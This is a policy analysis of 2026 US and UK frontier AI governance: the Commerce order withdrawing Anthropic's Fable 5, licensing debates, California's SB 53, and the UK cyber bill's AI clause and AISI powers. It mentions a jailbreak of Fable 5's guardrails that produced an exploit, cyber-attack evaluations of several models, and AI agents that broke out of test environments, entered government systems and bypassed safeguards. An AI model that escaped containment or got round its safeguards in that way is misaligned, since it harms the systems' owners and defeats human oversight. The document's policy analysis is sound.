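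Commerce could reply that a model's answers do give away the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, arguing that if laborious reverse engineering does not make a program a controlled release, laborious questioning should not make a model's answers one either. The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

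Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if Fable 5 gave a user instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon, that answer could be an export. But this theory by itself would justify blocking particular answers, whereas the letter named the models themselves. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, and Anthropic disputes that they were.

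In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein notes that the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such use.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The complaint argues that Commerce went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for an injunction to block.

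Legion also argued on free-speech grounds that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". A separate law on economic sanctions protects such materials from controls, and the export rules have a similar exception for published software. Both protections reflect the First Amendment, which makes courts suspicious of any requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing. Courts have not settled how far it protects a model's output. They could well decide that it protects a model's answers but not its weights. A licensing law with clear standards and prompt court review might survive either way, but a secret letter with no stated standard would be harder to defend.

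### Does this amount to licensing?

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model. Critics say developers of the most capable models now need the government's consent anyway, a situation they call de facto licensing.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the government's actions amount to licensing. In its account, the government forces one company's models off the market, asks the next company to hold back, approves that company's early customers and then tells it when it may launch. No single step is a licence, but the paper argues that a company that sees all of them will conclude that it should ask the government before releasing a model. The center is a progressive think tank, but people on the right have reached the same view. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*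 (2026) calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing". Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI, told Fortune that the country had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos.

Officially, the US has no licensing regime for AI models, and Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licence. Olaizola Rosenblat reads that disclaimer as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. OpenAI described its delay as voluntary. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that the administration had not suddenly become more heavy-handed.

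This position is hard to maintain because Lutnick wrote on X, when the controls ended, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order's disclaimer also gives it little support, because the disclaimer does not apply to export controls.

The critics are mostly right that developers need the government's consent to release models with the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic declined to pause such a model and lost it within days, and OpenAI agreed to wait. Two cases in one month don't establish that every frontier model needs consent, and weaker models have not been treated the same way. But the source who spoke to Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as "what's happening with models of that caliber", which suggests that the government has a policy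 for the most capable ones.

This system gives companies very little guidance compared with a real licensing system. An applicant for an ordinary licence can look up the requirements, receive a decision with reasons, and appeal it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that nobody, including the government, knows what a developer must do to satisfy the government. Agencies finished a framework in August that could have clarified this, but it is secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

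Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving early access to a new model for the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

The government also lacks any measure between doing nothing and a shutdown, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether Washington will reach for a kill switch each time somebody reports one. Anthropic has proposed a way of sorting serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each on four points:

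- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this would have been useful on 12 June, since the two sides disagreed mainly about the first point. It would be better for CAISI or another public body to do the scoring, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

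McGuire is more sympathetic to the officials than most critics are. He thinks they recognised a real danger and dropped a hands-off policy that no longer made sense, although he calls the result reactive and chaotic. If a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5, he does not see how the government could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. Export controls would be poorly suited to stopping one, because they generally do not apply to software that its owner has already published.

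### Security or a grudge?

The government and Anthropic had been in a dispute since the winter. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human control. In late February and early March, Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

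By June, a federal judge had found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The government later had to give the court its evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim".

So when Lutnick's letter arrived, many people assumed it was another government move against Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged that assumption by celebrating and writing that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and called the order's breadth unprecedented.

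The stated reason was the jailbreak. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's guardrails. He described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The technical evidence does not support Sacks's description. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. That was Anthropic's own test, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists similarly wrote in an open letter that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

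Officials may have had a broader worry. One told Axios that the model had to stay restricted until the government hardened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. This is a more serious argument than the jailbreak, because Mythos-class models had been finding flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could fix them. It also fits the request to OpenAI. But it would have justified a short delay for every model of similar ability, and Commerce sent a letter only to Anthropic.

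The GPT-5.6 request only partly answers the question of whether the government was singling Anthropic out, though Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought it answered it. Officials plainly worried about the abilities of such models whoever made them, so a grudge cannot be the whole explanation. But OpenAI got a polite request before launch, while Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice after launch. Anthropic's refusal to pause explains some of that difference, and bad feeling probably explains some too, since each side had little reason to trust the other during a tense day of calls.

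Confusion inside the government made things worse. The executive order gave Commerce only a consulting role in cyber reviews, yet Lutnick was the official who had a legal power to use. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, and that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about who should lead the response. A company trying to avoid a shutdown would have had to satisfy at least three senior officials who did not agree with one another.

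### Congress

Many critics of the June order want the government to have the power to stop a release, provided Congress defines it. Amodei had called for such a power days before he lost Fable 5. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the president. It concedes that another administration might legitimately have acted as Trump's did. The argument for a statute is strong because Congress can create a licence or a power to block releases, and an executive order cannot.

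Several bills touch on the problem:

- **The Great American AI Act.** Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, led a group that released it in early June as a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment that nobody has formally introduced. Bracy mentions rumours that the White House helped to shape it.
- **The CAISI bill.** Obernolte's separate bill to establish the center in law would make it harder to starve or dismantle, but that alone would not settle who may stop a release.
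- **The Remote Access Security Act.** If the Senate passed it too, Commerce would have a much firmer basis for controlling use of American models from abroad. It would make another order like June's easier to defend.
- **The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.** Members introduced both in the summer. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

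In June, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI ahead of the midterm elections. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to hold hearings on the Anthropic order and demand the secret framework without anyone else's approval. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto it and an override takes two-thirds of each house.

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, and many Democrats want binding safety rules, so a bargain is possible, but Republicans are split. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has called federal efforts to override the states bad policy, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has attacked unrestrained AI development.

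### The states

California has gone furthest with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

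SB 53 gives California no power to test a model or block its release. It does make mandatory some things that are voluntary under the federal system, most importantly reporting on models that have not been released to the public. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. As amended, it is due to take effect in January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

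In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to follow California's SB 53 unless a judge strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

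## The UK's missing legal powers and the proposals to create them

Parliament has given AISI no statutory powers. AISI can test a model with the developer's agreement and report any problems to the developer, but it has no legal means of stopping the model's release.

In 2024 Labour promised a law on frontier AI, but Britain still has none. In October 2026 the government instead added an AI clause to a cyber security bill late in its passage through Parliament. The clause could give British authorities their first legal powers over frontier developers, though these would probably be narrower than its critics fear.

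### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot require developers to share their models. If a developer refuses, AISI has to wait for the public release and test the version that every customer gets. AISI also cannot decide when a developer shares a model, so a company that hands one over two days before launch breaks no rule.

AISI also cannot require anyone to report an incident. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards, and no British law required developers to tell AISI about it.

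AISI also cannot delay a release. In October Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," as quoted in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Developers could lawfully ignore this advice.

*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI had early access, ran excellent tests and found a serious danger, the company would still decide what to do based on its own assessment.

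The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. But the act is for emergencies that are happening or about to happen, and ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The powers would be poorly suited to postponing a product launch because of a worrying test result.

### The promised frontier AI law

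In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim more vaguely and did not list an AI bill.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he wanted a law within about a year that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The law would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which is a public body with some independence from ministers.

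In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with Donald Trump's new administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament that would cover copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright probably made legislating harder, because musicians, authors and AI companies were already fighting bitterly over it, and few of them had strong views on testing for dangerous capabilities.

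Kyle moved to another department that September. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department responsible for the promise, and peers pressed ministers in an urgent question on what would happen to AI policy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

Burnham's ministers have sounded keener on legislation than their predecessors did. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in October. But *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), which set out measures for Parliament the same day, did not include a frontier AI bill. Narayan offered to consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. As of early December 2026, that bill is the closest thing to the law Labour promised.

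### An AI clause in a cyber security bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the most significant reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade. It updates regulations from 2018 that require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends those rules to several new groups, most of which a minister described in a Lords debate in July 2026 reproduced by Westminster Brief:

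- data centres above a certain size
- large load controllers, which manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances
- large and medium-sized managed service providers, which run or protect other organisations' IT
- critical suppliers, meaning companies that a regulator designates because essential services depend on them

AI developers are not on the list. Two peers, Beeban Kidron and Tim Clement-Jones, tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill covered AI developers anyway. The amendment, published by UK Parliament, would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service, which already included search engines. It was a probing amendment, which members table to make a minister explain what a bill means. Both peers follow technology closely, so their need to ask suggests that the original text was unclear.

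The bill would require the organisations it covers to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both would go to the organisation's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Organisations would have to report a significant breach of their systems even if the service kept running. Some providers would also have to warn affected customers.

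These rules would have covered only the victim's side of an incident like those of 2026. If an AI agent under test in California broke into a British hospital's records, the hospital would have to report the break-in, but the developer would have to report its agent's role only if a regulator had designated the developer as a critical supplier. If the agent tried to break in and failed, probably nobody would have to report the attempt.

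Narayan took up this problem in the October statement, promising to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses and how the rules could cover loss of control. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again.

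Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. In Smith's account, officials could inspect an AI company or test its systems largely when they chose. They could also order a developer to do its own testing, and ministers could penalise a company that refused. The two descriptions are compatible, because an authority investigating why an agent attacked a hospital may well need to inspect the developer and test the model. But powers that ministers justify as a way to investigate incidents could later be used for routine supervision, and Smith is right to worry about how much discretion they leave.

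Most of the detail will come in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act. So developers cannot yet tell from the bill exactly which tests they might have to run, what counts as a near miss or how quickly they would have to report one. The government has promised to consult industry before making the secondary legislation. Parliament can approve or reject such legislation but normally cannot amend it, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979.

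The same October package would restrict information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American agencies could therefore receive British incident reports. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are outside those groups, although their testing institutes belong to the same international network as AISI.

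Smith complained that Parliament would have almost no time to examine the clause, and expected the only real opportunity to be Monday 26 October. MPs also had a chance on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, though debates at that stage are usually short. The Commons made further amendments, which the Lords are due to consider on 7 December. Both houses must agree on the text before the bill can become law. A government with a majority in the Commons can usually keep a clause it wants, so the AI clause will probably survive.

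### Which companies the clause would cover

Smith thinks the clause would let Britain regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Others read it as limited to essential services. The bill's general rules on scope suggest that Smith is right about location but overstates how many companies the clause would affect.

According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill applies to organisations that provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. But it covers only organisations that provide one of those services or supply someone who does. The government has also consistently presented its AI changes as protection for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities. A regime like this would have little effect on a foreign company that makes a chatbot for teenagers and has no customers among essential services.

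An AI developer would most likely come under the bill as a critical supplier. When the government introduced the bill, a regulator could designate a supplier only if four things were true:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the rules already cover.
2. It relies on computer networks or information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential or digital service.
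4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in at least part of the UK.

The fourth condition excludes many cases. A hospital that uses Claude to draft letters, for example, could go back to typing them. An electricity company that let a model balance its network would find it much harder to do without the model, so the model's developer would be more likely to meet the condition. Narayan told MPs in February that the critical supplier rules could also cover smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

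Smith argues that the developer of an open-weight model could also become a critical supplier if a data centre or energy company built on the model. This is doubtful under the original test, because a laboratory in Hangzhou that posts a model's weights online does not, in the ordinary sense, supply a British power company that downloads them. The regulator could still hold the power company responsible for using the model safely. To cover the laboratory, the new AI rules would need a looser test than the one for other suppliers.

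The limit to essential services may do little to exclude companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because their models are general-purpose and their customers include banks, hospitals and governments. As essential services use AI for more of their work, each leading developer will probably meet the four conditions in at least one of them. The clause could then cover most of the companies that Labour had in mind in 2024, but it would regulate them because of their British customers rather than the power of their models.

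That difference affects timing because a company becomes a critical supplier by supplying something, which normally happens after a model's release. Regulations might require a developer that already has this status to test its next model before launch, but a new company with an extremely dangerous first model would have no British customers and so no duties. The clause is therefore a weak substitute for a right to see models before release.

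The bill also would not give AISI a veto over releases. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* (2026) notes that the bill would let ministers direct organisations to act when an incident may affect national security. A minister could presumably use this power to tell a water company to disconnect an AI system, but the developer could keep selling the system to everyone else.

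Some members of both houses wanted a stronger emergency power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. The campaign group ControlAI published the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. In September, peers called for an "AI kill switch", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

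This kind of switch would work best against a system running in Britain. If an agent was attacking British hospitals from servers in Virginia, turning off a data centre in Slough would not stop the attack, and might disable the tools the hospitals were using to defend themselves. The power could still be worth having, because operators could work out in advance how to isolate a system quickly. But it would not replace the ability to examine a model before it is deployed.

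### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons committee published its report on 18 November, a month after the government tabled its clause. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the committee, and seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party. The committee's recommendations do not bind ministers.

The committee praises AISI's expertise but concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps, which the table lists alongside what British law and policy offered in early December 2026.

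| Gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | None in law for frontier models; companies set their own thresholds |
| Statutory access to models | None; the cyber bill may allow some testing of suppliers to essential services |
| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI tests by consent; the government is exploring technical methods of verification |
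| Controls on training, containment and internal use | None specific to frontier models |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers publish what they choose |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The cyber bill covers essential services and some providers; near-miss reporting is under consideration |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | No power designed for model releases |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | None |
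| Liability and redress | General law on negligence and defective products, which is unsettled for software |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law, which covers reports of crime, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety |

Mandatory access would be much less useful without a definition of unacceptable risk, because a regulator that found a dangerous ability would have no agreed standard for judging it. A power to halt deployment would need that definition even more. The American order against Anthropic in June showed what can happen when officials have to invent the standard during a crisis.

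The committee makes recommendations on each gap and suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights that people can enforce
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

It wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

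The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest change for developers. Britain already takes this approach to workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable and leaves much of the detail to regulations and guidance. A general duty suits a fast-moving technology because Parliament does not have to predict each new danger. But employers can learn what "reasonably practicable" means from decades of accidents and court cases, while a developer deciding whether to release a model with new abilities would have very little precedent to draw on. The duty would therefore need detailed guidance from someone who understood how models are tested.

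The committee also presents regulation as good for growth, though the case for its proposals is stronger on safety. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. It argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI. That may be true, but the estimates don't show how much of the gain depends on trust, or whether new laws would increase trust enough to justify the cost of complying with them.

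Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The cyber bill may be law by then. The government could say the bill addresses the gap on incident reporting and part of the gap on access, but it would struggle to say the same of most of the other gaps.

### Should the tester also regulate?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued in 2024 that voluntary access let companies control what AISI could examine and when. It also argued that evaluation does little to protect the public unless somebody can act on the results, and it wanted testing to be part of a wider system of regulation.

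Supporters of voluntary access usually reply that it has often gone deeper than a law could easily require. A court can order a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make the company's engineers explain an odd result or mention a problem that the testers have not thought to ask about. OpenAI has shared unreleased safeguards and internal details of its safety policies with AISI, whereas a company that expected a fine might have responded through its lawyers.

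This is a good argument for keeping voluntary cooperation, but it does not rule out a legal minimum. Airlines and drug companies share much more with their regulators than the law requires, partly because the regulators could otherwise make life difficult for them. Cooperation can also stop for reasons unrelated to AISI's conduct, as happened in September 2026, when Britain lost early access to some American models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument looks stronger now than it did when companies were merely slow to keep their promises.

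If Parliament creates new powers, it will have to decide who holds them. ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, wants to give the powers to AISI. AISI already employs people who know how to test frontier models. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI and the AI companies for similar people, and could take years to become competent, during which the models would keep improving.

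The committee would give the powers to a regulator separate from AISI. In its report, the committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says both need protection. A regulator has to give companies notice, hear their objections, record its reasons and defend its decisions in court, and researchers who joined AISI to study how models behave might not stay to do that work.

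There are two further reasons to separate the regulator from AISI. AISI now sits close to the prime minister's office, next to a taskforce whose job includes spreading the use of AI. That gives it influence, but a regulator there would face pressure whenever a safety decision threatened an investment. AISI can also cause incidents, as its tests did in July 2026. It published a frank account of what went wrong, but if it had been the regulator, it would also have had to decide whether to penalise itself.

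The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, also favours new powers but would keep AISI as a technical body without a regulator's role. Its position is close to the committee's, differing mainly on whether Britain needs a new regulator. Ministers or existing regulators could, for example, hold a legal right to obtain a model and ask AISI to test it. The drawback is that it could become unclear who should act. If AISI reported a danger and the energy, health and data regulators each left it to another, the developer would carry on as before.

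Britain already divides the work in a similar way in cyber security. The NCSC gives technical advice and will receive incident reports under the new bill, but regulators for each sector enforce the rules. In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates why aircraft crash without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the industry. Pilots and engineers have more reason to be candid with investigators who cannot take away their licences.

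These examples are reasons to keep AISI out of enforcement. ControlAI's worry about delay is serious, but Parliament could address much of it by at first giving the access power to a minister, who would have to take AISI's advice. A small regulator could take over later. It would need enough technical staff to understand and challenge AISI's findings, but not to repeat every test.

Even this arrangement would make developers more reluctant to share material with AISI, because they would know that its findings could reach somebody with the power to act on them. Parliament could reduce that reluctance by letting AISI keep some material confidential, such as early prototypes shared for research, while requiring it to pass on evidence of serious danger. Companies would then have a reason to dispute which category each result belonged in, so the law would have to define the categories carefully.

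### Binding developers based abroad

Most of the companies that Britain would want to regulate have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament can regulate foreign companies that offer services in Britain, as the cyber bill does, but enforcing the rules against them is difficult. The committee's description of these companies as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach" is therefore too pessimistic as a statement of law.

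Ofcom, the communications regulator, has already faced this problem. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and the site had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A company with no staff, offices or bank accounts in Britain can ignore a British fine.

Frontier developers have more to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. All three sell to British businesses and want British government contracts. Kennedys puts the highest general penalty under the cyber bill at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of £800 million. If the AI rules carry the same penalties, a large developer could not treat the fines as a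 routine expense.

It could, however, leave Britain out of a launch. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith treats this as evidence that regulation already limits Britain's access. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain the 7%. The EU does have binding rules for general-purpose models, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. This suggests that a modest British law would delay few releases, though an average is little guide to how much it would hurt to miss the best model of the year.

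Britain would feel such a loss quickly, because its defences rely on these models. In two pilot programmes, government experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan's October statement. Before penalising an American developer, a minister would have to consider whether that company's tools were protecting the tax system.

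A British access law could put pressure on an American company that did not want to share its model, but it could do very little if the US government forbade a willing company to share. The company would almost certainly obey the government that could shut it down. The US government might take the developer's side even in an ordinary dispute over a fine, since the Trump administration has told its own testing centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A statute would therefore give Britain more bargaining power over access before release, but Britain would still have to negotiate. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had kept its access through talks with the companies and the US government.

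Open-weight models are even harder for Britain to regulate. It could punish a British company that used a dangerous one, but it could not make a Chinese laboratory submit the model for testing.

A British law requiring developers to report serious safety incidents and summarise the risks of models they use internally would be relatively easy to enforce. Developers in California already have to do both under the state's SB 53, so the British law would add little work and give them few grounds for complaint. It would also let AISI learn about dangerous models that developers had not offered it for testing. A power to block a worldwide release would be much harder to enforce, because Britain could only block the release in Britain.

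In the longer term, the committee wants a treaty. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. The United States and China both belong to the G20. If both joined the convention, it could cover developers beyond the reach of British law, but each country would have to accept limits on its own companies.

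## British-American cooperation and the 2026 dispute over access

The British and American institutes began testing models together in 2024 and were still doing so in July 2026. That September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House reportedly dropped the request within weeks, but neither government has published the terms.

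### The 2024 agreement and the first joint tests

Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to AISI's summary, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. The memorandum was not a treaty, and it did not bind the companies. An institute could presumably share access to a model only if the developer agreed.

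The institutes first used the agreement to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. In December they tested OpenAI's o1 for the same abilities but did not test its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the two models with older ones.

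Neither model was far better at hacking than older models. On the American institute's set of 40 public challenges, the new Sonnet solved 13 and o1 solved 18, while the best older model solved 14. o1's 18 included three cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison solved. In tests of safeguards, publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's protections in most cases.

The institutes gave the developers the results before launch and published them four weeks after launch for Sonnet and about two weeks after for o1. AISI's list of publications includes no later joint report on an American model, although both institutes kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic.

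### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its members compare methods and run tests together. In July 2025, for example, they tried out methods for testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

By February 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as AISI and CAISI had. It met in Seoul in July, but it has never given its members a right to see unreleased models, so it was little help to AISI in September.

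AISI also has agreements with other governments, including Australia's (May 2026) and Germany's (June 2026). These agreements can spread the work of testing among more people, but they cannot replace access to American models because neither country has a developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and CAISI published the assessment about a week after the launch, early enough to warn defenders before anyone could download the model.

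The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the models was much clearer in a second test. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits, which let an attacker run code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

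Even so, AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access. AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected defenders, whereas Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3.

Cooperation was easy in this case. Kimi K3 was already on the market, so the institutes needed no special permission to test it, and there were no American trade secrets to protect. Both governments also wanted to know how far Chinese developers had got.

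### How AISI lost access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only for approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model for testing, though it had given similar American organisations access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

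The first stories presented this as Anthropic's own choice. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites Financial Times sources who described concern inside the British government and AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

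Anthropic's announcement had hinted at another explanation. It said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

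The timing was awkward for Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

Nobody has published ONCD's request, so it is still unclear when ONCD made it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying, and the company probably withheld Mythos 5.1 for that reason. But Anthropic may have acted before the request arrived, perhaps because it expected one.

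### The reasons each side gave

The official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official also said that the developers were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

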